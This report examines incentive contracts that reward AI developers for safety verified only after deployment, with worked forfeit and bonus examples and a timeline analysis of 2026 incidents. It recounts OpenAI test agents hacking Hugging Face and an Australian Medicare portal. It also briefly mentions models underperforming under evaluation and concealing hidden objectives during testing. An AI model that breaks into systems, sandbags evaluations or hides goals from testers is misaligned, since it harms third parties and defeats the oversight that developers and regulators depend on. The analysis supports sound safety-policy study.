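# Incentive contracts for AI developers when safety is verified only after deployment

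## The problem of rewarding safety that shows only later

The developer of an AI system has to decide how carefully to test it, and often whether to release it, before anyone can know how it will behave in use. Some of this becomes known later, when a serious failure occurs or several years pass without one. An incentive contract ties payments to these outcomes. A regulator can fine the developer after a failure, a customer can withhold part of the price until the system has a clean record, and a court can award damages to victims. Each of these is meant to give the developer a financial reason to test carefully, even though outsiders cannot observe the testing.

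A safety outcome is a result of deployment, such as a serious failure or its absence, that a payment can depend on. Ex-post verification means establishing a fact, in a form that a court or a contract can use, only after someone has made the decision it bears on. Economists developed most of the theory of payments that depend on later verification for insurance, employment and public decisions. Very little of it concerns AI, so anyone who applies a result to AI developers has to show that its assumptions still hold.

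### From contract to payment

A full scheme runs through seven steps.

1. The payer or the lawmaker fixes the terms: which safety outcomes count, who verifies them, and what each party then owes.
2. The developer builds and tests the system, and chooses how much care to take.
3. The developer reports what it knows about the system's risk. Some schemes collect reports from outside evaluators too, and simple ones skip this step.
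4. The regulator, the customer or the developer itself decides on release.
5. People use the system.
6. A safety outcome occurs and, after a delay (the verification lag), someone establishes it well enough to trigger a payment.
7. The money changes hands.

Payments can depend on the safety outcome, but the release decision cannot, because it is made before the outcome exists. Matsushima (2018) builds a theory on this difference in *Implementation without Expected Utility*. A "central planner" must choose before he can observe the true state of affairs. He learns it later, from something like a follow-up survey, and then sets payments by comparing what each participant said with what turned out to be true. The paper concerns group decisions in general, and this report applies it to AI.

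*An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) describes a shorter sequence with no report. The principal (the party who pays) posts a payment for each possible outcome. The agent (the party who does the work) then picks an action that the principal cannot see, an outcome occurs, and the principal pays. An AI developer poses both the problem of getting truthful reports, which Matsushima's sequence suits, and that of getting careful work, which the shorter sequence suits.

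Regulators or customers could pay for safety or enforce it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), an economic model of the AI supply chain, compares the main tools a regulator could use. Audits and fines raise spending on safety without public money, but they cut profits and may slow adoption. Subsidies raise both safety spending and profits, but the regulator has to fund them. In the same model, businesses that build on an AI system bear safety-related costs themselves and will pay more for access to a safer one. According to *Teaming Up with AI* (2026), several prominent AI providers already promote outcome-based pricing, although if the market settles near monopoly prices, only customers with bargaining power may be able to negotiate it. Such pricing mostly rewards good work on a task, which a customer can judge fairly soon. A public customer, such as a health service, could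 add a similar term about failures to its purchasing contracts, but it would have to wait much longer to learn whether the developer had met it.

Because insurers pay claims, they have a reason to ask about precautions before setting a premium. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) examines whether insurers could act as regulators in this way for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Courts can also impose liability where no contract exists. In September 2026, several US senators pressed for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models, arguing that it would give companies more incentive to prevent misuse and attacks by rogue AI agents (Grande, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, 2026).

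### What outsiders cannot see

A regulator that could watch every test and read every result could pay developers for care and punish them for carelessness. Two gaps in its knowledge prevent this.

Hidden effort is care the developer takes that the other party cannot observe. Economists call the resulting problem moral hazard. According to a popular account from the Nobel Prize organisation (2018), it arises only when the parties' interests conflict and one party cannot fully observe what the other does. An insurer that saw every careless act could cover all true accidents and refuse to cover recklessness. Suppose an AI developer announces that it has red-teamed a model, meaning that it had people attack the model's safeguards. Outsiders can read the summary, but they cannot tell whether the attackers tried the hard cases or stopped at the first clean result. The *International AI Safety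 Report 2026* (2026), a broad review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, finds that policymakers have limited access to information about how developers test and monitor their systems.

Inspections can reveal some safety effort before its results are known, but they cost money. *Contract Design With Safety Inspections* (2023) models an agent that may skip a costly safety step unseen and a principal that can send inspectors. In the model, more inspection is not always the principal's best response, particularly when safety is expensive, and the optimal contract pays the agent more when the cost of safe practice rises. A legal duty of care also requires someone to judge the developer's effort. US senators have discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers take reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit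 to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Reuters could not establish what would count as reasonable. A payment tied to a failure needs no such definition, because the payer does not have to judge the effort.

Hidden information is what a developer knows about its system's risk that others do not. Developers know which safety problems arose in training and how a model scored on internal evaluations, and the *International AI Safety Report* notes that much of this stays undisclosed. An internal test might find that a model gives an attacker far more help than the published evaluations suggest. The developer would then know about a risk that the regulator does not, even though it was not careless in running the test. Disclosure rules can help, but *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that evaluation methods and results can contain trade secrets, which a company may reasonably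 fear will leak to competitors.

The payment has to make care worthwhile when the developer's effort is hidden, and honesty worthwhile when its information is hidden. In practice the two problems occur together. *Contracts under Moral Hazard and Adverse Selection* (2020) studies a principal who sees only the outcome, when the probability of that outcome depends on both the agent's actions and the agent's type (adverse selection is the problem caused by hidden types). After an AI failure, a regulator would similarly struggle to tell whether the developer was careless, the system was of an unusually risky kind, or a careful company had bad luck. Payment also cannot elicit information that nobody has, and developers cannot always predict what a newly trained model will do.

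### A hypothetical developer

Suppose releasing a new system is worth $900m to its developer, before the cost of extra testing. Careful testing costs $40m more than hasty testing and lowers the chance of a serious verified failure within three years from 10% to 2%. A failure does $5bn of harm, all of it to other people. These figures are invented, and the harm is deliberately larger than any on record. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (November 2026), a note by the law firm Baker Botts, says that the leading laboratories' recent incident reports show no damages above $1bn so far.

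| | Careful testing | Hasty testing |
|---|---|---|
| Value of release to the developer | $900m | $900m |
| Extra cost of testing | $40m | $0 |
| Chance of a serious verified failure | 2% | 10% |
| Expected harm to others | $100m | $500m |
| Developer's gain if it bears none of the harm | $860m | $900m |
| Developer's gain minus expected harm | $760m | $400m |

Expected harm is the chance of failure multiplied by the $5bn. Careful testing lowers it by $400m and costs $40m, so it leaves the developer and the people at risk $360m better off in total. But a developer that bears none of the harm makes $860m if it tests carefully and $900m if it tests hastily, so it tests hastily, even if it has no malice and judges the risk correctly.

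Real developers do bear some of the harm they cause, through lawsuits, lost customers and damaged reputations, so the example is extreme but plausible. The *International AI Safety Report* argues that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that many AI harms fall on third parties. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of models that make cyberattacks easier. The costs fall mainly on victims and institutions, and developers do not fully account for them when deciding whether to release a model. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue on theoretical grounds that as the cost of automating work falls faster than the cost of checking it, it becomes rational for individual companies to deploy unverified systems while the risk spreads to everyone else.

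Customers could supply the missing incentive by paying at least $40m more for a carefully tested system. They would do so only if failures harmed them and they could tell which system they were buying. In the example, neither condition holds, because the victims are outsiders and the testing is hidden.

Waiting three years does not reveal who was careful either. If developers' risks are independent, about 90 of 100 hasty developers would on average reach the end of the period without a serious failure, compared with 98 of 100 careful ones. Dütting and colleagues use a small numerical example to show that an outcome can be more likely under one action than another without proving which action the agent took. Paying by results therefore rewards some hasty developers and punishes some careful ones. It can still encourage care, because developers weigh the odds before choosing how to act.

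### Three terms from economic theory

How a developer looks at the odds is a question of its own. Expected utility is the rule of valuing a gamble by the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes, where utility is a number for how good each outcome is to the person choosing. With a chance of failure *p*, the rule reads:

expected utility = *p* × (utility if the system fails) + (1 − *p*) × (utility if it does not)

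Dütting and colleagues use the simplest version, in which utility is money and the agent maximises its expected payment minus its cost. If the hypothetical developer had to pay for all the harm, its expected payoff would be $760m for care and $400m for haste, so it would choose care. A company that dreads bankruptcy can give a $5bn loss a much lower utility than the money alone suggests and still follow the rule, but it breaks the rule if it treats a 2% risk as zero.

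A social choice function states the decision the designer wants in each possible state of the world. Suppose the state is the system's true chance of failure and the $900m is the whole benefit of release. Release then does more good than harm if the chance of failure multiplied by $5bn is less than $900m, which means the chance must be below 18%. So one social choice function for the example is to release the system if its risk is under 18% and to hold it back otherwise. Release is the right decision at both 2% and 10%, which is why the base example is about how the developer tests. If an internal test put the risk at 25%, the right decision would be to hold the system back, but a developer that bore none of the harm would still want to release it.

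The regulator does not know the risk, so it cannot apply the function directly. It needs a mechanism, a set of rules that turns participants' reports into a decision and payments. Matsushima formally defines a mechanism as having three parts: the messages each participant may send, a rule that selects a decision based on the messages, and a rule that sets payments based on the messages and the later verified state. In his 2007 Nobel lecture in economics, Maskin describes implementation theory as the study of when a designer can find a mechanism whose predicted outcomes match the desired ones.

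Matsushima proves that such mechanisms exist under strong conditions, and he does not assume expected utility. His proof is hard to apply to AI because the state itself becomes verifiable in his model. In the example, people can verify only whether the system failed, and they cannot tell from a failure whether the risk had been 2% or 25%.

### Why approval before release does not settle the matter

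A regulator could try to avoid this problem by testing systems itself and approving only the safe ones. In the United States this remains a proposal. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, and it rules out mandatory licensing. As of October, the administration had not published the framework (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*). According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, a bill introduced on 10 November would require a 30-day review, which could be extended by 30 days, and would let the developer deploy if the government missed its deadline.

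Mandatory review would catch some dangers, but tests before release are a weak guide to behaviour afterwards. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report*, language models fine-tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models. Models sometimes perform worse under evaluation than elsewhere, which can hide a dangerous ability. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that most assessments look at a single model in isolation, while real deployments involve many users and other AI systems. Review time is also short. If the hasty developer's 10% risk were spread evenly over three years, even sixty days of real use would have only about a 0.5% chance of revealing the failure.

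Some legal scholars instead want more regulation before release. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) collects their arguments that AI harms can go unnoticed or resist measurement, and that rules made in advance may prevent harm, whereas a lawsuit only compensates for it. Unnoticed harms are a serious problem for any payment by result, because they trigger no payment. But *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that even sophisticated checks in advance cannot reliably anticipate harms that emerge only in deployment, and concludes that governance after the fact needs more attention. A developer that stands to lose money over any serious failure has a reason to look for failures that a reviewer did not think to test for.

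### What a scheme has to supply

The first requirement is an outcome that someone outside the company can observe and prove. A day-long outage is easy to prove, but it is much harder to show how much an AI system contributed to a cyberattack. Courts may then struggle to decide whether the developer, the customer or the attacker caused the loss.

The payment must also be large enough to make care worthwhile for the developer. In the example, care costs $40m and cuts the developer's chance of having to pay by eight percentage points, so that cut must be worth more than $40m to the developer. The payer or the court must also be able to collect the money. A company with no assets beyond the $900m from this release could not cover $5bn of harm, whatever the contract said.

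Lastly, the developer has to believe that the other side will keep its promise. A customer that has held back part of the price may look for reasons not to pay it after three good years. A government may be unwilling to impose a ruinous fine if hospitals and banks depend on the company's systems. If the developer expects the government to waive the fine, the fine gives it no reason to spend the $40m.

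## What can be verified after release, and how soon

A payment can depend on a safety outcome only if the outcome meets four conditions. The parties have to define it before release, so that neither can change the definition once they know what happened. Someone has to observe it. An investigator has to be able to trace it to one system, or the wrong company may pay. And it has to be hard for the developer to hide, because the developer loses money if others find out.

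The "serious failure" in the running example does not yet pass the first test. A usable clause might cover any event within three years in which the system's actions caused others at least $100m in losses, and it would name the body that decides. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose that a public authority set such definitions. The authority would fix the highest acceptable probability of failure, and the range of inputs over which the system must meet it, before anyone ran the statistical test. A second tester could then repeat the test against the same threshold. Levy and Perl demonstrate the method on an automatic braking system, where it is fairly clear what counts as a wrong answer, but nobody has a comparable list of wrong answers for a general-purpose model. The method also measures only the model's own errors, not deliberate attacks.

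### Four outcomes a payment could depend on

Harm is the most natural candidate. Deaths and financial losses are easy to define, and victims have every reason to report them. Tracing harm back to a developer's carelessness is harder. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, points out that a safeguard can stop a failure before it reaches anyone, and that harm can come from misuse or from a system working as intended. For harm that does start with a failure, he splits the expected loss per use into three factors:

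expected loss = (chance of failure) × (chance that the failure leads to harm) × (average severity of the harm)

The developer controls much of the first factor, but customers influence the other two through the permissions they grant and the checks they keep. Suppose two developers test equally hastily, but only one sells to customers who require human approval for every large transaction. A payment tied to harm would favor that developer, although it took no more care than the other.

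Incidents that cause no harm, such as a break-in that damages nothing, happen more often than disasters and so provide more information. They are also easier to miss, because nobody has a loss to complain about and the only trace may be in the developer's own logs.

Auditors can report findings about a named system without waiting for it to fail, but there are limits to what a clean audit can prove. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that behavioural tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability but not that it lacks a hidden objective, because a model that conceals an objective during testing produces the same results as a model without one. They cite a study in which simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations caught 95–99% of deceptive responses, with false alarms on 1% of honest ones.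 Independent auditors do not currently get the access needed to run such checks. A contract can therefore reasonably tie a payment to a specific defect that an auditor finds, but paying a bonus when the auditor finds nothing is riskier.

A failure rate in use is the number of failures divided by the number of uses, and the contract has to define both. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines published safety results in which developers counted uses differently. An OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at a single task, an Anthropic result counted tasks with 30 attempts at each, and Google's Gemini report allowed between 5 and 30 attempts depending on the task. Rates based on these different counts are not directly comparable. A rate reported as 0% without the number of trials may not mean zero failures, because the developer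 may have rounded it.

| Outcome | Can the parties define it in advance? | Will anyone observe it? | Can they trace it to one system? | Can the developer suppress it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Yes, for deaths and financial losses | Usually, though sometimes late | Often disputed | With difficulty, if victims know they are victims |
| Incident without harm | Only with careful drafting | Often only the developer | Usually, given the logs | Yes, in many cases |
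| Audit finding | Yes, for specified tests | Yes, on the day of the audit | Yes | Partly, by limiting access |
| Failure rate in use | Yes, if the contract fixes what counts as a use | Only with complete logs | Yes | Yes, unless an outsider does the counting |

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose each trial of a system fails with probability *p*, and the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the odds in another. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below *p*, a tester needs a clean run so long that a system with rate *p* would produce it at most 5% of the time:

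(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

By the rule of three, *n* trials without a failure put an upper bound of about 3/*n* on the failure rate. Srivastava gives the exact figures: 29 such trials for a rate below 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials, or about 47,000 if one of them fails.

A short run without failures is weak evidence that failures are rare. In an experiment on rare tool failures, *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) used at most 50 trials for each test condition. At a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000, 95% of such runs contain no failures, and all 30 runs at that rate had none. From any one of those runs, an observer could conclude only that the rate was below about 6%.

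For very rare failures, the required record becomes impractically long. Levy and Perl note that aviation rules allow a critical function such as flight control to fail at most once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this from experience alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Aviation regulators instead require a fully documented development process for the software.

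In the running example, a trial is a three-year deployment, because the 2% and 10% are chances of failure over three years. A regulator would need 29 independent deployments without a failure to show that the risk was below 10%, and 149 to show that it was below 2%. One developer with one system provides only one trial. If the regulator initially thought careful and hasty testing were equally likely, three years without a failure would raise its estimate of the probability that the developer was careful from 50% to only 52%. A failure would raise its estimate of the probability that the developer was hasty from 50% to 83%.

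Counting individual sessions does not solve this problem, because the risk per session is so small. If the system handles a million sessions a day, a 10% risk over three years is about one failure in 10 billion sessions. Ruling out a rate that high would take about 31 billion sessions without a failure, or 85 years of use.

A payer that wants to punish failures doesn't need to estimate the failure rate, because it only has to prove that a failure happened. The estimate matters when a contract pays for a low failure rate, or when a regulator wants to check a developer's forecast. A later section covers what a contract can achieve with such partial evidence.

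### Why uses of one system are not independent trials

The rule of three overstates the evidence for safety if the trials are not independent, and in deployment they seldom are. Every copy of a model has the same flaws, so an input that causes a failure for one customer will probably cause it for others. Customers also repeat the same tasks. Suppose 30,000 clean sessions come from 300 customers who each repeat one task, and the system either always handles a given task safely or always fails at it. The record then contains only 300 independent trials, so the upper bound on the share of unsafe tasks is 1%, rather than the 1 in 10,000 calculated by counting every session as a separate trial.

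Conditions also change. Attackers look for weaknesses and share what works, so a year without successful attacks may only show that nobody had found the method yet. Developers update their systems, and a customer may connect an old model to new tools. Srivastava proposes labeling each piece of evidence with an expiry date and the exact configuration it came from, so that changing one component cancels only the evidence that depended on it. He has not tested the proposal in practice. Under such a rule, a developer that updated its model every few months might never accumulate three years of evidence about any one version.

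Letting a developer choose the counting period also creates bias, because the developer would choose a period with few failures. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) offers a partial remedy. It calculates an upper limit on the total probability of failures not yet seen, and the limit is designed to hold simultaneously at every point during testing. A tester can therefore stop as soon as the limit falls below an agreed threshold, without fixing the number of trials in advance. The guarantee assumes that inputs are drawn independently from one unchanging source, which is more realistic for a controlled test than for public use.

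### How long verification took in two cases

Two incidents in 2026 have timelines detailed enough to measure the verification lag. Both involved OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, and both happened during OpenAI's internal testing. A contract clause limited to failures of released products would not have covered them, but they still show how long it takes to establish who was responsible.

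The first victim was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, dates the intrusion to 11–13 July, relying partly on unnamed sources. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. By then the company knew that an AI agent had broken in, but not which model the agent used. OpenAI staff found clues in their own logs on 18 or 19 July, and the two companies first spoke about the attack around 20 July. OpenAI said the Reuters account contained "several inaccuracies" but did not identify them.

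The second victim was a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from documents tabled in parliament. The agent gained access early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of past test and training runs. OpenAI e-mailed Services Australia, which runs the portal, on 10 September. Staff there saw the message the next day and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the e-mail, and the public heard on 24 September. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay that day and promised that the investigation would also cover why government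 systems had failed to detect the breach.

| Days after access began | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Victim knew of the breach | 5 at most | 84 (read OpenAI's e-mail) |
| Developer knew its agent was responsible | 7–8 | 54 at most |
| Developer contacted the victim | about 9 | 83 |
| Victim confirmed the vulnerability | – | 88 |
| Developer's role became public | 10 | 97 |

The difference is mostly due to detection. Hugging Face noticed its intrusion, whereas Services Australia did not notice the Medicare breach. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary inquiry in October that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's e-mail. In both cases the evidence that tied the incident to OpenAI was in the company's own records. If a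 payment scheme had relied on outsiders, they would have established the harm to Hugging Face but not who owed the money, and they might never have learned of the Medicare breach.

Better monitoring can shorten the lag. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI now watches training runs in real time, and KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports that this let the company alert the New South Wales government to a later breach within 48 hours. But the developer decides how much to monitor, so a contract cannot treat the lag as fixed.

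The lag also affects how long money has to stay at risk. If a payer released the hypothetical developer from its obligations after three years, and every failure took 88 days to verify, about 8% of the failures in that period would be verified too late. A contract can avoid this by covering failures that occur within three years and allowing more time for claims.

### Duties to report incidents

Reporting laws are meant to bring out information that only the developer has. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", but it sets no number of days. The voluntary Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, sets deadlines for a first report: within two days of learning that the model was involved in a serious and irreversible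 disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that signatories take on these duties for a model's whole life cycle, including before deployment.

Article 73 of the same Act sets a separate reporting duty for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or policing. *Reporting Timelines (2/10/15 Days)*, a compliance guide, gives the deadlines as two, ten or fifteen days, depending on severity. The EU has postponed its main requirements for high-risk systems, so Article 55 is currently more relevant to frontier developers.

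California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. As enacted, it requires frontier developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of the incidents it lists involve death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm, so developers would usually not have to report a breach that only exposed data. Seth and Sankarapu observe that SB 53 kept an earlier, vetoed bill's focus on catastrophic risk but dropped that bill's requirement for third-party safety assessments.

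These deadlines start when the developer learns of an incident. If a 15-day limit had covered the Medicare breach, it would have expired on 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI's e-mail. It would not have shortened the 54 days that passed before OpenAI recorded the breach.

### Why punishing reported incidents can backfire

A developer that must pay for every incident it reports has a reason to keep quiet. Suppose the forfeit for a verified incident is *F*, outsiders would discover a concealed incident with probability *q*, and a developer caught concealing one pays an extra penalty *G*. Reporting costs *F*, and concealment costs *q*(*F* + *G*) on average. A developer that cares only about expected money will report if

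*G* > *F*(1 − *q*)/*q*

If a developer would forfeit $500m by being honest and concealment has a 50% chance of being discovered, the extra penalty for concealment must exceed $500m to make honesty worthwhile. If the chance of discovery is 10%, the penalty must exceed $4.5bn. SB 53 caps its civil penalty at $1m per violation. That penalty alone would make honesty worthwhile only if the chance of discovery were above 99.8%. Reputational damage and other legal penalties would also deter concealment, so the real gap between the existing and required penalties is smaller. It is likely to be widest for incidents that harm nobody and leave few traces outside the company.

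The forfeit can also discourage a developer from looking for past incidents. Information Age reports that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day on computing to search its past records for them, and had notified over 100 organisations. A company that owed a large sum for each incident it found would have to pay that on top of the cost of the search.

None of this proves that fear of punishment caused the delay in Australia. Kwon said OpenAI waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone. He also told the inquiry that the company would welcome mandatory reporting, and Anthropic took the same position. Companies may well support a duty to report while resisting a large payment for each report.

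A contract could penalize developers for unreported incidents and treat prompt reports leniently. For many unintentional violations in US aviation, a pilot who reports to NASA's confidential reporting system within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the regulator. Full leniency would give developers less reason to prevent incidents, because they could escape every payment by reporting. A scheme could reserve its large payments for serious harm, which victims can often report themselves, and use incidents without harm mainly as information.

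### Systems that nobody releases

Every outcome discussed so far can be observed only if someone uses the system, so a system that the regulator refuses to release has no deployment record. Courts face the same problem, called selective observation, when they decide on bail, because a judge can learn whether a defendant would commit another crime only if the defendant is released.

Suppose an internal test puts the hypothetical system's risk at 25%, above the 18% limit for release, and the regulator refuses to allow its release. If the true risk was only 5%, expected harm would have been $250m against a benefit of $900m, so the refusal cost society $650m. Because the system was never released, no later event will reveal the mistake. An evaluator that exaggerated every risk could repeatedly block good systems without an observed error, whereas understating risks would eventually lead to a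 visible failure. If payments depend only on observed errors, evaluators have a reason to overstate risks.

The systems a regulator releases are the ones that looked safe in testing, so their record gives little indication of whether the tests are accurate for systems that looked dangerous. Releasing a few rejected systems at random would provide the missing comparison, and lenders sometimes do something similar by approving a few loans they would normally reject. But releasing a rejected AI system would be hard to justify when one failure could do $5bn of harm. A trial with a few users and limited permissions is safer, but the worst failures may be impossible under those conditions.

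## Bonuses, forfeits and staged payments for unobserved care

Even if someone can verify a serious failure after deployment, the parties must decide how much money should depend on it. The sum must be large enough that the developer does not gain by cutting corners, but not so large that the developer may be unable to pay. The minimum is easiest to find for a risk-neutral developer, one that cares only about its average financial gain and not about how much the possible results vary.

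### The smallest stake that makes care worthwhile

Suppose the hypothetical developer must pay a forfeit *F* if someone verifies a serious failure within three years. Careful testing costs $40m and leaves a 2% chance of paying. Hasty testing costs nothing extra and leaves a 10% chance. In millions of dollars, the developer's expected gains are:

careful testing: 900 − 40 − 0.02*F*

hasty testing: 900 − 0.10*F*

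Care is at least as profitable as haste if 0.08*F* ≥ 40, so the forfeit must be at least 40/0.08 = $500m. The general condition is:

stake × reduction in the chance of losing it ≥ cost of care

With a stake of exactly $500m, the developer expects $850m whether or not it takes care, so a real contract would set the stake slightly higher. The stake includes everything the developer loses because of a verified failure, whoever receives it. If a failure would also cost the developer $200m in cancelled orders, a forfeit of $300m is enough.

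A $500m stake is only a tenth of the $5bn harm, so the developer would still skip some worthwhile precautions. Suppose one more round of tests would cost $15m and cut the risk from 2% to 1%. It would reduce expected harm to other people by $50m but the developer's expected forfeits by only $5m, so the developer would skip it. The stake also wouldn't stop a bad release. A developer that knew its system was certain to fail would still gain $900m from releasing it and lose only $500m. The stake has to equal the whole harm for the developer to judge every precaution, and the release itself, as society would.

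The 10% and 2% in the example are chances of a verified failure. Suppose they were instead the chances of any serious failure, and investigators could verify only half of those. The developer would then have a 5% chance of paying after hasty testing and a 1% chance after careful testing, and the stake would have to double to $1bn. Delay matters as well. A developer that discounts future money at 10% a year values a dollar due in three years at about 75 cents today. With *c* for the cost of care, Δ*p* for the cut in the chance of failure, *v* for the share of failures that someone verifies, *r* for the developer's discount rate and *t* for the years until payment, the condition becomes:

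*F* ≥ *c*(1 + *r*)ᵗ / (*v* × Δ*p*)

| Case | Smallest stake |
|---|---|
| Every failure verified, immediate payment | $500m |
| Every failure verified, payment 88 days later | $512m |
| Every failure verified, payment three years later | $666m |
| Half of failures verified, immediate payment | $1bn |
| Half of failures verified, payment three years later | $1.33bn |

A lag of 88 days, as in the Medicare case, barely changes the stake, but missing half of all failures doubles it. A payer should therefore usually spend its verification budget on finding more failures before trying to confirm them faster.

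The payer also has to estimate how much difference care makes. If careful testing in fact lowered the risk only from 10% to 6%, a $500m stake would make care worth $20m to the developer, half of what care costs.

### Paying for success or charging for failure

A payer could offer the $500m as a bonus if three years pass without a verified failure. A careful developer would collect it 98% of the time and a hasty one 90% of the time. Being careful would therefore be worth $40m to the developer, as it is with the forfeit, but the bonus would cost the payer an expected $490m if the developer is careful.

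| | $500m bonus | $500m forfeit |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's expected gain, with or without care | $1,350m | $850m |
| Average payment if the developer is careful | $490m to the developer | $10m from the developer |
| Cash the developer must find after a failure | None | $500m |

The payer spends $490m on average to buy $40m of care. Economists call the other $450m a rent. The developer can collect almost all of it by luck, since even hasty testing usually ends in a clean record. Careful testing prevents $400m of expected harm to the public, so a government offering the bonus would spend more than the value of the harm it prevented. The rent is a transfer to the developer rather than a loss to society as a whole, but taxpayers might reasonably object to paying it.

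A bonus can also encourage a developer to release a system that is too risky. If an internal test put the system's risk at 25%, the developer should hold it back, but a bonus it can earn only by releasing the system adds $375m to the expected gain from release.

A forfeit has neither of these drawbacks, but the developer must be able to pay it. Suppose the company has no assets beyond what it earns from this release, and investigators verify half of serious failures. The company cannot pay the required $1bn, so after a verified failure it would lose everything it has, which is $860m if it tested carefully and $900m if it did not. On average it keeps $851m with careful testing and $855m with hasty testing, so it chooses hasty testing. A larger forfeit would not change this, because the company already loses everything after a verified failure. One way to ensure there is money to collect is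 to make the developer deposit some before release, as a later section discusses.

A holdback can avoid much of this problem. A customer that would have paid $600m on delivery can pay $100m then and $500m after three clean years. If the total price stays the same, the holdback gives the same incentive as a forfeit, and nobody has to recover money from a company that has already spent it. The developer may ask for a higher price to cover the wait and the risk, in which case the customer still pays some rent. A regulator can't use a holdback unless it is also a customer.

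### Giving the developer the whole result

*A Principal-Agent Model for Ethical AI* (Yoo and Giannetti, 2024) adapts a textbook model of hidden effort to AI. In it, a user hires a developer, who chooses a high or low level of "ethical alignment", meaning effort to make the system follow ethical principles. A high level costs the developer more and makes large benefits to the user more likely. The user sees the benefits, π, but not the effort.

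For a risk-neutral developer, Yoo and Giannetti show that a simple payment rule solves the problem:

*w*(π) = π − α

The developer receives the whole benefit and gives up a fixed sum, α. Because α is the same whatever the developer does, it does not affect the choice of effort. The developer picks the level that maximises benefit minus cost, which is the level the user would have required if the effort had been visible. The user sets α so that the developer earns just enough to accept. Users who want more alignment have to pay for it, because it raises the developer's costs.

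The equivalent scheme in the running example would let the developer keep the $900m and charge it the full $5bn after a failure. The developer would test carefully and would hold the system back if it knew the risk was above 18%. But a failure would leave it more than $4bn in debt, and the model sets no limit on what a developer can lose. The model also counts only benefits to the user. If the victims are outsiders, a user and a developer could sign an ideal contract and still ignore most of the harm. Yoo and Giannetti acknowledge a different weakness, which is that real developers may not respond to incentives as predictably as the model assumes.

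Yoo and Giannetti's results change if the developer is risk-averse. When the user can observe the level of alignment, the best contract pays a risk-averse developer a fixed fee, because there is no reason to expose it to luck. When the user cannot observe it, pay has to vary with results, so the developer bears some risk. Yoo and Giannetti note that this causes a loss but do not work out the best contract for that case.

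### Risk aversion and the choice of evidence

A risk-averse developer would accept a lower average gain for more certainty. Shareholders with many investments may not worry much about one company's bad luck, but managers who could lose their jobs probably do. Suppose the developer owns only the proceeds of this release and values its wealth by its logarithm, a common formula in which each extra dollar matters less the more one has. It then chooses care once the forfeit reaches about $395m, because each dollar it loses matters more than the one before.

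However, a forfeit also exposes the careful developer to risk. With a $395m forfeit, that risk is as bad for the developer as a certain loss of about $3m on top of the average forfeit. With an $800m forfeit, the equivalent loss is about $29m. The developer would want a higher price to compensate for the risk, so the payer has a reason to avoid setting the stake far above the minimum or attaching money to events that careful testing cannot influence.

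In 1979, Bengt Holmström generalized this second point into the principle that pay should depend on a piece of evidence if, and only if, the evidence is informative about effort. Economists measure how informative evidence is with a likelihood ratio, which divides its probability under one choice by its probability under another. In the example, a serious failure is five times as likely after hasty testing as after careful testing, while a clean record is only about 1.09 times as likely after careful testing as after hasty testing. The failure is much stronger evidence, but it is also rare.

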